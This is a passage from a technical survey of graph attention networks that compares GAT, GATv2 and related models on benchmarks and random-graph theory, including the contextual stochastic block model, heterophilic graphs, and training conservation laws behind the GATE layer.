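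Lim, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Messages Boost Graph Representations*, had less success with GATv2. They trained each model from 10 random starting points on 4,000 graphs and tested it on another 1,000. Their comparison included two models that don't use attention weights: PNA, which combines several summaries of the neighbours, such as the sum and the maximum, and their own SIR-GCN, which transforms each neighbour's vector in a way that depends on the receiver. The table gives average test accuracy, with standard deviations for GATv2.

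| Number of keys | GCN | PNA | GATv2 | SIR-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.99 ± 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.88 ± 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.74 ± 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.56 ± 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.60 ± 0.40 | 1.00 |

The GCN did no better than guessing, because its fixed weights give every query node the same summary of the keys. GATv2's large spread with 50 keys suggests that some runs nearly solved the problem while others learned little. A narrow layer is unlikely to be the reason, since Lim and colleagues used 200 hidden units for 50 keys, compared with 128 in the original experiment. The problem was the same in both experiments, so the runs failed because of training rather than a limit on what GATv2 can represent.

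The results for PNA and SIR-GCN also show that a model can solve DictionaryLookup without attention. High accuracy on this task therefore does not establish that a model has learned useful attention weights, which need to be checked directly.

### Results on standard benchmarks

Brody and colleagues also compared the models on larger datasets from the Open Graph Benchmark. The first four rows below are node-prediction tasks, and the last two are link-prediction tasks, where the model predicts missing edges. The measures differ between datasets, but higher is always better. For GAT and GATv2, the table gives the better of the results with one attention head and with eight.

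| Dataset | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT | GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-arxiv | 71.74 | 71.49 | 71.59 | 71.87 |
| ogbn-products | 78.97 | 78.70 | 79.04 | 80.63 |
| ogbn-mag | 30.43 | 31.53 | 32.20 | 32.61 |
| ogbn-proteins | 72.51 | 77.68 | 78.63 | 79.52 |
| ogbl-collab | 44.75 | 48.10 | 42.37 | 42.85 |
| ogbl-citation2 | 80.04 | 80.44 | 79.84 | 80.33 |

GATv2 beat GAT on all six datasets, by 0.3 to 1.6 points, and the differences were statistically significant when Brody and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 runs. But GraphSAGE, which has no attention, did best on both link-prediction datasets. Brody and colleagues suggest that these tasks may not need attention, or that dynamic attention helps most when nodes have many neighbours. Nodes have an average of 8 neighbours in ogbl-collab and 597 in ogbn-proteins.

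The largest reported gain came from QM9, where models predict 13 chemical properties of molecules. GATv2's error was 11.5% lower than GAT's on average, but only about 6.7% lower when one property is excluded. On that property, GAT's error was 52.4 with a standard deviation of 42.6 over five runs, so some of GATv2's advantage on QM9 may come from more stable training.

In another test, Brody and colleagues added random edges to ogbn-arxiv and ogbn-mag, up to half the number of original edges, and trained on the altered graphs. GATv2 lost less accuracy than GAT as the number of added edges grew. Brody and colleagues suggest that dynamic attention helped the model distinguish real edges from added ones, which is plausible because whether a citation makes sense depends on both papers. Comparing the average attention weights on real and added edges would test this explanation directly.

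More flexible scoring did not always improve accuracy. Brody and colleagues also tried dot-product attention, which can rank neighbours differently for different receivers but is less flexible than GATv2. For example, if three neighbours' vectors lie on a straight line, the middle one can never score strictly highest, because the score changes steadily along the line. With one head, the dot-product model scored 76.5 on ogbn-products and 63.5 on ogbn-proteins, compared with 79.0 and 70.8 for a one-head GAT.

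### Reading a GAT weight

A high GAT weight may reflect the neighbour in general rather than its relevance to the receiving node. If a trained head on a citation network gives one paper a large neighbour term, it will rank that paper above neighbours with smaller terms for every paper connected to it, whether the connection reflects a central idea or a passing mention. Comparing the same neighbour across several receivers would reveal this, but a drawing of one neighbourhood cannot, because the weights look specific to the node in the middle.

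Differences in sharpness can also easily be mistaken for differences in how selectively nodes depend on their neighbours. In the first worked example, the same two neighbours have a weight ratio of 7.4 for one receiver and 1.5 for another. The ratios differ only because the receiver's own term moves both sums above or below zero.

Averaging attention weights over several heads can hide the shared ranking. Suppose two receivers have the same two neighbours and no others, and a second head reverses the neighbour terms to −1 and 1. A receiver with terms of 3 in the first head and −3 in the second gives the first neighbour an average weight of 0.64, while a receiver with terms of −3 and 3 gives it 0.36. Their averaged rankings differ, although both receivers rank the neighbours identically within each head. A model with many heads can therefore produce some receiver-specific behaviour, which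 may be how the eight-head GAT fitted the DictionaryLookup training data.

None of this makes the weights wrong as a description of the layer's calculation, since a neighbour with a larger weight really does count for more in the average. The mistake is to treat the weight as a judgement about the pair. A shared ranking may also be adequate for some tasks. Brody and colleagues report that Veličković agreed GAT suited datasets such as Cora, which might have an underlying ranking of globally important nodes. The near-uniform weights on Cora suggest that trained GATs made little use of even that. (A related limit, which *Graph Attention Retrospective* (2022) describes, is that the original GAT score cannot keep only the edges within classes.)

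### Whether training uses the extra flexibility

GATv2 can learn rankings that depend on the receiver, but training may not produce them. *Optimization and Interpretability of Graph Attention Networks for Small Sparse Graph Structures* (Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues, 2023) shows one reason for this. In the version of GATv2 with separate matrices for the receiver and the neighbour, the gradient for the receiver's matrix can be zero even when its values are far from optimal.

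If an entry of the vector inside LeakyReLU has the same sign for every member of a neighbourhood, a small change in the receiver's contribution to that entry shifts all the scores by the same amount and leaves the softmax weights unchanged. The receiver's contribution affects the weights only if the entry is positive for some members and negative for others.

All nodes share the matrix, so an entry's gradient can still be nonzero if a few neighbourhoods have mixed signs. But small, sparse graphs, such as the traffic scenes that Neumeier and colleagues study, are less likely to contain such neighbourhoods. If the receiver's matrix stays poorly trained, the scores do not depend properly on the receiver. Whether this happens depends on the data and the random starting values. This might also explain why some of Lim and colleagues' runs failed, although they did not examine the gradients.

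The static ranking does not explain the near-uniform weights on the citation networks either. Da Costa and Modenesi's GATv2-equivalent models also had nearly even weights there, as do GATv2 models on some heterophilic graphs. In the first layer of Li and colleagues' Cora models, the weights within a neighbourhood differed by at most about 2% of the largest weight, and undoing LeakyReLU's shrinkage would raise that to only about 10%.

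## What can be proved about attention weights in a random-graph model

It is hard to know which neighbours a layer should favour in a real dataset. In a random-graph model, the researcher sets how informative the features and edges are, so this question has an exact answer. Fountoulakis and colleagues use such a model in *Graph Attention Retrospective* to prove when attention can distinguish helpful neighbours from misleading ones, and what the weights look like when it cannot.

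### The contextual stochastic block model

The contextual stochastic block model generates a graph of $n$ nodes, each assigned to one of two classes by a fair coin flip. The nodes' feature vectors follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, and every feature has standard deviation $\sigma$ within each class. Two nodes share an edge with probability $p$ if they are in the same class and $q$ if they are not. The graph is homophilic if $p > q$ and heterophilic if $p < q$. If $p = q$, the edges carry no information about the classes.

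Only $x_i$, the component of node $i$'s features along $\mu$, depends on the node's class. Its mean is $\|\mu\|$ in one class and $-\|\mu\|$ in the other, so the natural way to classify a node without the graph is to check the sign of $x_i$. The accuracy of this rule depends on the ratio $\kappa = \|\mu\|/\sigma$. It classifies 69% of nodes correctly when $\kappa$ is 0.5, 84% when it is 1, and 98% when it is 2.

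The theorems hold with probability approaching 1 as the graph grows. Most of them also require $p$ and $q$ to be at least of order $\log^2 n / n$, so that every node has close to its expected number of neighbours.

### Clear features

In the paper's "easy regime", $\kappa$ grows faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$. The largest of $n$ Gaussian noise terms is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, or $3.7\sigma$ for 1,000 nodes, so no node's $x_i$ has the wrong sign in this regime.

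Even here, the original GAT score cannot separate edges within classes from edges between them. If each edge is plotted as a point $(x_i, x_j)$, edges within a class cluster in the two opposite corners where both numbers have the same sign, and edges between classes cluster in the other two. A GAT score rises with a weighted sum of the two numbers, so any cut-off divides the plane along a straight line, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. This is the XOR problem. It is closely related to GAT's shared ranking, since nodes in the two classes would need opposite rankings of the same neighbours.

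Fountoulakis and colleagues solve it with a two-layer score. Writing $\ell$ for LeakyReLU and $R$ for a positive scaling factor, the score is

$$e_{ij} = R\big[\ell(x_i + x_j) + \ell(-x_i - x_j) - \ell(x_i - x_j) - \ell(x_j - x_i)\big]$$

With LeakyReLU's usual slope of 0.2, $\ell(z) + \ell(-z) = 0.8|z|$, and the score simplifies to

$$e_{ij} = 1.6\,R\, s_{ij} \min(|x_i|, |x_j|)$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if $x_i$ and $x_j$ have the same sign and −1 if they do not. With $R = 1$, the values 2 and 3 give a score of 3.2, and 2 and −3 give −3.2. GATv2 can compute this score, because it also applies LeakyReLU before the final weighted sum.

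Theorem 3 of the paper shows that in the easy regime this score is positive on every edge within a class and negative on every edge between classes. Corollary 4 gives the resulting weights when $p \geq q$ and $R$ is suitably chosen. Each neighbour of the same class gets about $2/(np)$, and neighbours of the other class get almost nothing. With $n = 1000$, $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, a node has about 250 neighbours of its own class and 50 of the other. A plain average gives each neighbour a weight of 0.0033. The two-layer score raises this to 0.004 for neighbours of the same class and cuts it to nearly zero for the others. (If $q$ is larger than $p$, reversing the sign of the score keeps the edges between classes instead.) The layer then classifies every node correctly, even if $p$ and $q$ are so close that a plain average would mix the classes almost equally.

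However, Proposition 7 shows that the sign of $x_i$ already classifies every node correctly in this regime. For 1,000 nodes with $\kappa = \sqrt{2 \log n}$, the expected number of mistakes is about 0.1. The score can identify an edge within a class only because the features reveal the classes of both endpoints, so the edge is no longer needed to classify them.

### Noisy features

In the hard regime, $\kappa$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. By Theorem 9, any score computed from the two nodes' feature vectors misclassifies at least a fraction $2(1 - \Phi(\kappa))^2$ of the edges between classes, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This bound is about 5% at $\kappa = 1$ and about 19% at $\kappa = 0.5$.

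The statement needs a qualification because the proof concerns the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes overall. A score that is negative on every edge labels them all as between-class edges, so it gets every between-class edge right and every within-class edge wrong.

A direct calculation avoids this problem and gives larger numbers. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the best rule is to check whether $x_i$ and $x_j$ have the same sign. This rule fails when exactly one of them is on the wrong side of zero, which happens with probability $2\Phi(\kappa)(1 - \Phi(\kappa))$. So for any score, the average of the two error rates is at least about 27% at $\kappa = 1$ and 43% at $\kappa = 0.5$.

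A layer that cannot recognise edges may still classify nodes well. In the example with 250 and 50 neighbours, a plain average, which weights all neighbours equally, has a mean of $\frac{2}{3}\|\mu\|$ in one class and $-\frac{2}{3}\|\mu\|$ in the other. Averaging 300 features also reduces the noise to about $0.058\sigma$. At $\kappa = 1$ the signal is more than 11 times the noise, so the plain average classifies practically every node correctly, compared with 84% for the features alone.

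### What Theorem 10 establishes about even weights

Theorem 10 is about the original GAT score. It assumes that $\kappa$, $\sigma$ and the layer's parameters all stay below fixed constants as the graph grows. Then for all but a vanishing share of nodes, at least nine-tenths of the neighbours in each class have attention weights that satisfy

$$\frac{c}{|N(i)|} \leq \alpha_{ij} \leq \frac{C}{|N(i)|}$$

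where $|N(i)|$ is the size of the closed neighbourhood and $c$ and $C$ are constants that do not depend on $n$.

The theorem does not show that these weights are nearly equal, although Fountoulakis and colleagues describe them as uniform. The constants could be 0.1 and 10. If a layer gives a score of 1 to every edge within a class and −1 to every edge between classes, the weights differ by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. In the same example they are 0.0039 and 0.0005, both of which are of order $1/|N(i)|$. The theorem also places no limit on the weights of the remaining tenth of the neighbours. It does rule out a layer that gives negligible weight to most of the neighbours in one class as the graph grows, as the two-layer score does in the easy regime.

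Within these limits, how even the weights are depends on the size of the scores. The paper's synthetic experiments use $\sigma = 0.1$ and GAT parameters of length one. Two neighbours whose features differ by one standard deviation then differ by at most 0.07 in score, so their weights differ by at most about 7%. Multiplying all the features by ten would leave $\kappa$ and the difficulty of recognising the edges unchanged, but the weights of those two neighbours could then differ by a factor of two. A layer that cannot distinguish useful neighbours from the others therefore does not necessarily have near-uniform attention. With larger scores, its weights would be uneven and mostly reflect noise.

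For the same reason, Theorem 10 does not explain the near-uniform weights on Cora. It assumes that the parameters are bounded and does not address why training would keep them small.

### Perfect weights on noisy features

Theorem 13 assumes a layer that can distinguish edges within a class from edges between classes. For $p > q$, the layer gives within-class edges a score of $t$ and the others $-t$, regardless of the node features. The information needed to do this might come from informative edge features, for example.

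For any small $\varepsilon > 0$, and with $p$ and $q$ bounded away from 1, the layer misclassifies at least on the order of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ nodes if $t$ stays bounded and

$$\kappa \leq M \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n(p+q)}\,\big(1 - \max(p,q)\big)} \;\cdot\; \frac{p+q}{|p-q|}$$

where $M$ is a constant of order at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If $t$ grows with $n$, so that the layer ignores edges between classes almost completely, the last factor disappears. With $p = 0.5$, that factor is 1.5 for $q = 0.1$, 9 for $q = 0.4$ and 99 for $q = 0.49$. Ideal weights therefore help most when the graph is noisy. They cannot remove the rest of the bound, because an average over the right neighbours still contains some noise.

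The case $t = 0$ is a plain average, so the first bound also covers plain averaging. Fountoulakis and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for every graph attention model, but they could not prove it because real attention weights depend on the same noisy features that the weights are used to average.

In this theorem, failure means anything short of perfect classification. The $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ misclassified nodes are a fraction $n^{-\varepsilon}$ of the graph, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) restates the result as misclassifying a constant fraction of nodes, which is a stronger claim than the theorem proves.

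### Falling back on a node's own features

Theorem 14 holds for any $p$, $q$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$. If the scaling factor $R$ in the two-layer score is very large, the layer's output for each node has the same sign as $x_i$. The layer therefore does as well as the best classifier that uses only the features, even when the edges are pure noise. Setting $R = 0$ gives a plain average, so with the right $R$, attention can match the better of the features-only classifier and the plain average.

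Fountoulakis and colleagues attribute the result to the weight on the node itself, which can become exponentially large. This explanation is incomplete, because a node shares its top score with every neighbour on the same side of zero and at least as far from it. Suppose a node has $x_i = 1$ and four neighbours with values 2, 3, −2 and −3. For large $R$, the node and its two positive neighbours each get a weight of about 1/3, and the output is about 2. If $x_i$ changes to −1, the weight moves to the node and its two negative neighbours, and the output becomes about −2. The node's own feature decides the prediction, although the node's weight is no larger than that of either neighbour sharing its sign. Removing either of those neighbours would leave the sign of the output unchanged. The attention weights do not show this difference because the node's feature affects the output mainly through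 the scores.

Different attention weights can therefore produce perfect classification in the easy regime. With a moderate $R$, the layer averages fairly evenly over all neighbours of the same class, while with a very large $R$ it gives more weight to those whose features are at least as far from zero as the node's own. Fountoulakis and colleagues remark that there may be more than one type of good attention weights.

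This matters for anyone who treats one pattern of weights as the reason for a prediction. Two layers can give the same correct answer for every node while weighting the neighbours differently, so neither pattern shows which neighbours the task requires. (Researchers who study text models have had a similar dispute over alternative attention distributions.)

### Experiments with hand-set parameters

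Fountoulakis and colleagues checked the theorems on graphs with $n = 1000$, $p = 0.5$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and about 21 features, averaging over 10 trials. They set the attention parameters by hand from the theory, using the true direction of $\mu$ and $R = 1$, instead of training them.

They first fixed the distance between the class means and varied $q$ from about 0.05 to 0.95. With $\kappa$ at about 19, the two-layer score classified every edge correctly, and the weights favoured edges within classes until $q$ passed $p$, then edges between classes. The layer classified every node correctly at every $q$, as did the features alone, but the accuracy of the plain average depended on $q$. With $\kappa = 1$, the two-layer score misclassified a constant share of both kinds of edge, and its weights clustered around those of a plain average, as did GAT's.

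Next they fixed $q$ at 0.1 and increased the distance between the means. The two-layer weights for the two kinds of edge separated, but the original GAT's weights did not, again because of the XOR problem.

Moving the means apart also increases the magnitude of the scores. At $\kappa = 19$ the scores are close to 3 and −3, so the weights differ by a factor of around 400. At $\kappa = 1$ most scores are within a few tenths of zero, so the weights would be fairly even whether or not the scores reflected the classes. The experiments therefore do not separate the effect of noisy features from the effect of small scores.

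The tests on Cora, PubMed, CiteSeer and ogbn-arxiv used real graphs with altered features. For each dataset, the task was to distinguish one class from all the others. The researchers used the true labels to subtract each class's average feature vector, then added $\mu$ to one class and $-\mu$ to the other. This let them control $\kappa$, so the results do not show how informative the datasets' own features are.

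When the means were far apart, edges within classes had a much larger average weight than edges between them, and the layer classified nodes accurately. When the means were close together, both averages were very close to those for equal weights, and accuracy was poor. The weights within each neighbourhood could still be uneven, because these averages are taken over many neighbourhoods. The standard deviation was sometimes more than half the average weight, although differences in node degree alone would produce much of that spread.

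### When attention does worse than a plain average

In *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial*, a later paper on the same model, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared attention with plain averaging more directly. They gave each node a single feature and simplified the score to $t$ if two nodes' features have the same sign and $-t$ otherwise. They then calculated how one layer changes the signal-to-noise ratio of the features.

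If the features are very noisy and the graph is informative, attention makes things worse. For a bounded $t$, the variance after one layer is of order

$$\Big[(e^t - e^{-t})^2 + \frac{1}{n(p+q)}\Big]\,\sigma^2$$

With $t = 0$ only the second term remains, and it shrinks as nodes gain more neighbours. The first term does not shrink, because a node whose feature is positive by chance gives more weight to neighbours with positive features, so the average repeats the node's error instead of cancelling it.

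If the graph is noisy and the features are clear, a larger $t$ improves the ratio. But Ma and colleagues prove this only when $\kappa$ grows faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$, where every node can already be classified from its features. For moderately noisy features, they only conjecture that a small $t$ may help. Their synthetic test of the favourable case used 3,000 nodes and a $\kappa$ of about 5.7, at which a classifier using only the features would almost never be wrong. Accuracy rose with $t$ because stronger attention kept four rounds of averaging from mixing the classes.

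They also added Gaussian noise to the features of Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. A two-layer GAT beat a GCN when there was little noise but fell behind as the noise increased. A hybrid with attention only in the second layer stayed accurate at every noise level.

The theorem on deeper networks uses the same idea. A single attention layer classifies every node correctly if $\kappa$ grows faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$. With several layers, and $p$ and $q$ both proportional to $\log^2 n/n$ with $p > q$, it is enough for $\kappa$ to grow faster than $\sqrt{\log n}/\sqrt[3]{n}$. For 3,000 nodes these expressions equal 2.8 and 0.2. The network in the proof starts with plain averaging and switches to attention once the averaged features are clear enough for their signs to identify the classes, so most of the separation between classes comes from averaging.

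*Learnable Graph Convolutional Attention Networks* (2022) takes a related approach and computes the attention scores from features already smoothed by a plain average. In its synthetic tests with 10,000 nodes, GAT could not separate the classes in the hard regime for any value of $q$, while the smoothed version classified every node correctly when $q$ was small enough.

Another option is to make the weights more equal. In *Gating and Learnable Temperature for Graph Attention Mechanisms*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide all the scores in a layer by a learned number called the temperature. A high temperature brings the weights closer to equal. They prove that when the feature noise is extremely large, a high enough temperature improves how well the weighted average of the neighbours' labels separates the classes. Near-uniform attention works better in this setting because the scores contain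 almost no information.

In their benchmarks, adding a learned temperature to GAT raised accuracy on Cora from 80.8% to 81.4% but lowered it on ogbn-products from 78.9% to 77.9%. Accuracy alone does not show whether the model learned to flatten or sharpen its attention weights.

### Sparse graphs and trained models

Many real graphs are sparser than these theorems assume. For a graph of Cora's size, $\log^2 n$ is about 62, while Cora's papers average about four neighbours. Fountoulakis and colleagues expect similar results for sparser graphs but would need a different proof. *The Value of Depth in Message Passing on Sparse Graphs* (2026) shows that density can matter a great deal for plain message passing. In dense graphs, a couple of rounds of averaging mix the whole graph, whereas in sparse ones the information available through the edges limits what extra layers can add.

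The larger gap is that the theorems don't show which parameters a GAT would learn in training. They show only what some choice of parameters can achieve, or what no choice can. According to Ayday and colleagues, the only statistical guarantees for trained graph networks under random-graph models are for GCNs without nonlinearities.

Training can also produce very uneven weights under a different architecture and data model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What Improves the Generalization of Graph Transformers?*, analysed a one-layer graph transformer, in which a node can attend to nodes beyond its immediate neighbours. In their data, some nodes carry a pattern that indicates a class and the others carry irrelevant patterns. They proved that training concentrates the attention weights on the nodes with class patterns. Their proof assumes that the model's initial parameters already separate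 the patterns well, which gives the attention scores a clear signal.

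## Graphs where a node should ignore its neighbours

On Cora, a plain average works well, so a GAT loses little by learning near-uniform weights. This doesn't explain why GATs also spread their weights over the neighbours on some graphs where averaging lowers accuracy. That may be partly because of how GATs train.

### Even weights on heterophilic graphs

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterophily-Aware Graph Attention Network*, plotted how far the attention weights of trained two-layer models were from a plain average. The weights of GAT and GATv2 were very close to it. The study covers the three citation networks and five heterophilic graphs: the co-occurrence network Actor, the Wikipedia page networks Chameleon and Squirrel, and the university web page networks Texas and Cornell. They state the result only in general, without numbers for each dataset.

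The plot shows absolute differences, which are a weak test for nodes with many neighbours. Squirrel's nodes average about 76 neighbours, and equal weights at such a node would be 0.013 each. A neighbour with double that weight would differ from the equal weight by only 0.013. The measure is more informative for graphs like Texas and Cornell, where nodes average about three neighbours.

Wang and colleagues' results show where averaging over neighbours lowers accuracy. The table compares the graph models with a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network that uses only a node's own features. Each figure is the average accuracy over 100 runs with 60% of the nodes labelled for training.

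| Dataset | Node homophily | Perceptron | GCN | GAT | GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 0.16 | 40.3 | 33.3 | 34.4 | 34.9 |
| Texas | 0.09 | 89.3 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
| Cornell | 0.31 | 89.1 | 77.5 | 78.6 | 80.3 |
| Chameleon | 0.25 | 48.9 | 68.0 | 65.9 | 66.9 |
| Squirrel | 0.22 | 31.4 | 53.9 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| Cora | 0.83 | 76.0 | 87.2 | 87.4 | 88.4 |
| Citeseer | 0.71 | 76.0 | 80.8 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
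| Pubmed | 0.76 | 86.8 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

On Actor, Texas and Cornell, a GAT would do better if it ignored the edges. It could do this if each node put all its attention weight on itself, but it trails the perceptron, which doesn't use edges, by 6 to 11 points.

Chameleon and Squirrel are also heterophilic, but the GCN beats the perceptron by about 20 points on them, so low homophily does not by itself mean that a node should ignore its neighbours. *On Addressing the Limitations of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example in which plain averaging only swaps the features of two classes, which remain easy to tell apart.

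Attention weights can also be uneven on heterophilic graphs. For Cornell, da Costa and Modenesi report first-layer Gini coefficients of 0.44 for GAT, 0.50 for GATv2 and 0.34 for one version of their own layer. Differences in node degree inflate all three figures, but equal weights give the lowest Gini coefficient possible on a given graph. On Cornell that minimum is at most 0.34, so the GAT and GATv2 weights were uneven. The same reasoning applies to Wisconsin, another network of web pages, where GAT and GATv2 scored about 0.52 to 0.54 and the new layer scored 0.47.

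### Two different failures

A GAT can fail to weight a node differently from its neighbours, or fail to weight the neighbours differently from one another. Suppose a node has three neighbours. If the GAT assigns the node a weight of 0.97 and each neighbour 0.01, the node almost ignores its neighbours, but the GAT hasn't distinguished between them. If it assigns the node 0.25, one neighbour 0.75 and the other two 0, the node's own weight is the same as under a plain average, although the neighbours' weights are very uneven.

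Wang and colleagues' own model, HA-GAT, helps to show how much each failure hurts performance. A small GCN first sorts the nodes into three soft categories. The model then learns a weight for each pair of categories and another for a node's link to itself. One variant keeps all these weights fixed, and another learns only how much a node's own vector should count relative to its neighbours'.

| Dataset | Fixed weights | Learned self-weight only | Full HA-GAT |
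|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 33.4 | 41.7 | 42.0 |
| Texas | 78.9 | 88.2 | 91.8 |
| Cornell | 77.3 | 89.7 | 93.4 |
| Chameleon | 67.5 | 69.3 | 72.6 |
| Squirrel | 53.1 | 57.4 | 69.0 |
| Cora | 88.2 | 87.8 | 88.3 |

On Actor, Texas and Cornell, most of the gain comes from separating the node from its neighbours, which roughly restores the perceptron's accuracy. On Squirrel, distinguishing between neighbours adds 11.6 points, compared with 4.3 from separating the node from them. HA-GAT normalises its weights differently from GAT, so these gains only roughly indicate what a GAT loses.

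Wang and colleagues also tested a version that sets the weights from the nodes' true classes. It reached 63.4% on Actor and 92.3% on Chameleon. These scores do not show what better attention could achieve, because the weights around a test node depend on that node's own label, which leaks some of the answer into the model.

### A quantity that training conserves

Mustafa, Bojchevski and Burkholz (2023), in *Are GATs Out of Balance?*, found a constraint on how a GAT's parameters can change during training. They studied GATv2 with one shared matrix $W$ per layer and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between layers. Each entry of a layer's output vector, or hidden unit, has a row of incoming weights in $W$, one attention parameter $a$, and a column of outgoing weights in the next layer's matrix. For every hidden unit,

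$$\|w_{\text{in}}\|^2 - a^2 - \|w_{\text{out}}\|^2 = c$$

where $c$ is set by the starting values and stays constant during training.

The law follows from a symmetry. Doubling a unit's incoming weights doubles its output, because ReLU and LeakyReLU both scale with their input. Halving the attention parameter and the outgoing weights then cancels the effect, so the attention weights, the predictions and the loss all stay the same. Since the loss is flat in this direction, its gradients must satisfy

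$$\langle w_{\text{in}}, \nabla_{w_{\text{in}}} L\rangle = a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} + \langle w_{\text{out}}, \nabla_{w_{\text{out}}} L\rangle$$

Under gradient descent with very small steps, each squared norm changes at a rate of minus twice the matching term, so the changes cancel in the conserved quantity. Similar conservation laws hold for the original GAT, for separate matrices and for several heads.

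An attention parameter can therefore grow only if the incoming weights grow or the outgoing weights shrink. With standard starting values (Xavier initialisation), a unit between two layers of width 64 has squared incoming and outgoing norms of about 1 and an $a^2$ of about 0.03. For $a$ to reach 3, the squared incoming norm must exceed the outgoing one by about 9. Mustafa and Burkholz (2024) argue in *GATE* that the network cannot change these norms freely, because they also set the scale of its output. That would be one reason attention parameters stay bounded, as the random-graph theory assumes.

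The limit is soft, though. If the squared incoming norm rises to 4 and the squared outgoing norm falls to 0.25, their product is unchanged, so the scale of the signal can stay the same. Under the law, $a$ can then rise from about 0.18 to 1.9. Because the incoming weights have also doubled, this unit's contribution to the scores can become about 22 times larger.

This change constrains the next layer, whose incoming weights are this layer's outgoing weights. If every unit changed in this way, the next layer's attention parameters could not exceed about 0.5 unless its incoming weights grew again. Sharp attention is therefore hardest to achieve in several layers at once. The law does not apply to the last layer, which has no outgoing weights.

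The equation for the gradients holds at every step, but the norms are conserved only under gradient descent with tiny steps. Mustafa and Burkholz used the Adam optimiser in their experiments. It rescales each parameter's gradient separately, so the conserved quantity can drift, though they say it is still approximately conserved.

### Starting values

Mustafa and colleagues used the law to explain why deep GATs train badly. With seven classes and a width of 64, Xavier initialisation gives the last hidden units a squared outgoing norm of about 0.2, compared with an incoming norm of about 1. Under the gradient equation, relative changes in the earlier layers then tend to be small.

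The proposed remedy initialises all attention parameters to zero and rescales the other weights so that each unit's incoming and outgoing norms match. Every neighbourhood then starts with exactly equal attention weights. In a ten-layer GAT trained on Cora with plain gradient descent, this raised test accuracy from 39.3% to 80.2%. Zeroing the attention parameters without balancing the other weights did not solve the problem.

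Balanced starting values did not make shallow GATs more accurate on the heterophilic graphs. With two layers, accuracy on Actor was 27.3% with standard starting values and 26.6% with balanced ones (the version with orthogonal matrices). It was 60.0% with both on Texas, and 51.4% with standard and 49.8% with balanced values on Wisconsin. Mustafa and colleagues tracked changes in the parameters rather than the evenness of the attention weights, so their results do not show whether balancing made the weights more selective.

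### The two ends of an edge

When two connected nodes should ignore each other, node $i$ must score itself above node $j$, and $j$ must score itself above $i$. A single head of the original GAT cannot satisfy both conditions. GATv2 can, but Mustafa and Burkholz show that every hidden unit that helps one node ignore the other makes it harder for the other node to do the same.

In a GATv2 layer with a shared matrix, let $x$ and $y$ be one unit's values for nodes $i$ and $j$. Writing $\ell$ for LeakyReLU, the unit contributes $a\,\ell(2x)$ to $i$'s score for itself, $a\,\ell(2y)$ to $j$'s score for itself, and $a\,\ell(x+y)$ to the score of the edge in either direction. Since $x+y$ lies between $2x$ and $2y$, and LeakyReLU is increasing, the edge's contribution lies between the two self-contributions, so if it is lower than one of them, it is higher than the other.

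For example, if $a = 1$, $x = 1$ and $y = -1$, the unit adds 2 to node $i$'s self-score, −0.4 to node $j$'s self-score and 0 to the edge's score. This lowers $j$'s share of the weight at node $i$ and raises $i$'s share at node $j$. Adding a second unit with the signs reversed brings both self-scores to 1.6 and leaves the edge's score at 0, so each node gives the other about a fifth of the weight it gives itself.

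Two units can therefore be enough for one edge, but they partly cancel each other. Ignoring a whole neighbourhood also takes large scores. A node with ten equally scored neighbours needs a score about 5.2 above theirs to keep 95% of the weight on itself, more than three times the gap in the example. Mustafa and Burkholz conclude that GATs would need many units and large attention parameters, which the conservation law makes hard to reach.

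This argument applies only to separating a node from its neighbours. It does not rule out a node giving one neighbour much more weight than another.

### Separate parameters for self and neighbours

GATE, Mustafa and Burkholz's modified layer, has one attention vector for neighbours, $a_s$, and another for the node itself, $a_t$:

$$e_{ij} = \begin{cases} a_s^{\top}\,\text{ReLU}(U h_j + V h_i) & j \neq i \\ a_t^{\top}\,\text{ReLU}(U h_i + V h_i) & j = i \end{cases}$$

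ReLU's outputs are never negative, so throughout the graph, positive entries in $a_t$ raise self-scores and negative entries in $a_s$ lower neighbours' scores. If the ReLU outputs add up to 2 for every pair, setting every entry to 1.3 in $a_t$ and −1.3 in $a_s$ creates the gap of 5.2, even if all the nodes have the same features. Both vectors start at zero, so the initial attention weights are equal.

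GATE adds only one parameter per hidden unit to a GAT when $U$, $V$ and the matrix that transforms the features are the same. The conserved quantity then contains $a_s^2 + a_t^2$ in place of $a^2$, so the two vectors are constrained jointly, but neither needs to become very large.

### Tests with known answers

In their first test, Mustafa and Burkholz gave each node its own label as its input features, so a model that ignored the edges could classify every node correctly. The edges came from either Cora or a random graph with 1,000 nodes and about ten neighbours per node. The table shows the highest test accuracy during training.

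| Edges and labels | Layers | GAT | GATE | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, original labels | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | 2 | 94.6 | 100 | 98.8 |
| | 5 | 88.5 | 99.7 | 92.4 |
| Cora, random labels | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | 2 | 57.0 | 100 | 100 |
| | 5 | 36.7 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Random graph, 8 random labels | 1 | 99.2 | 100 | 100 |
| | 2 | 97.6 | 100 | 100 |
| | 5 | 38.4 | 100 | 100 |

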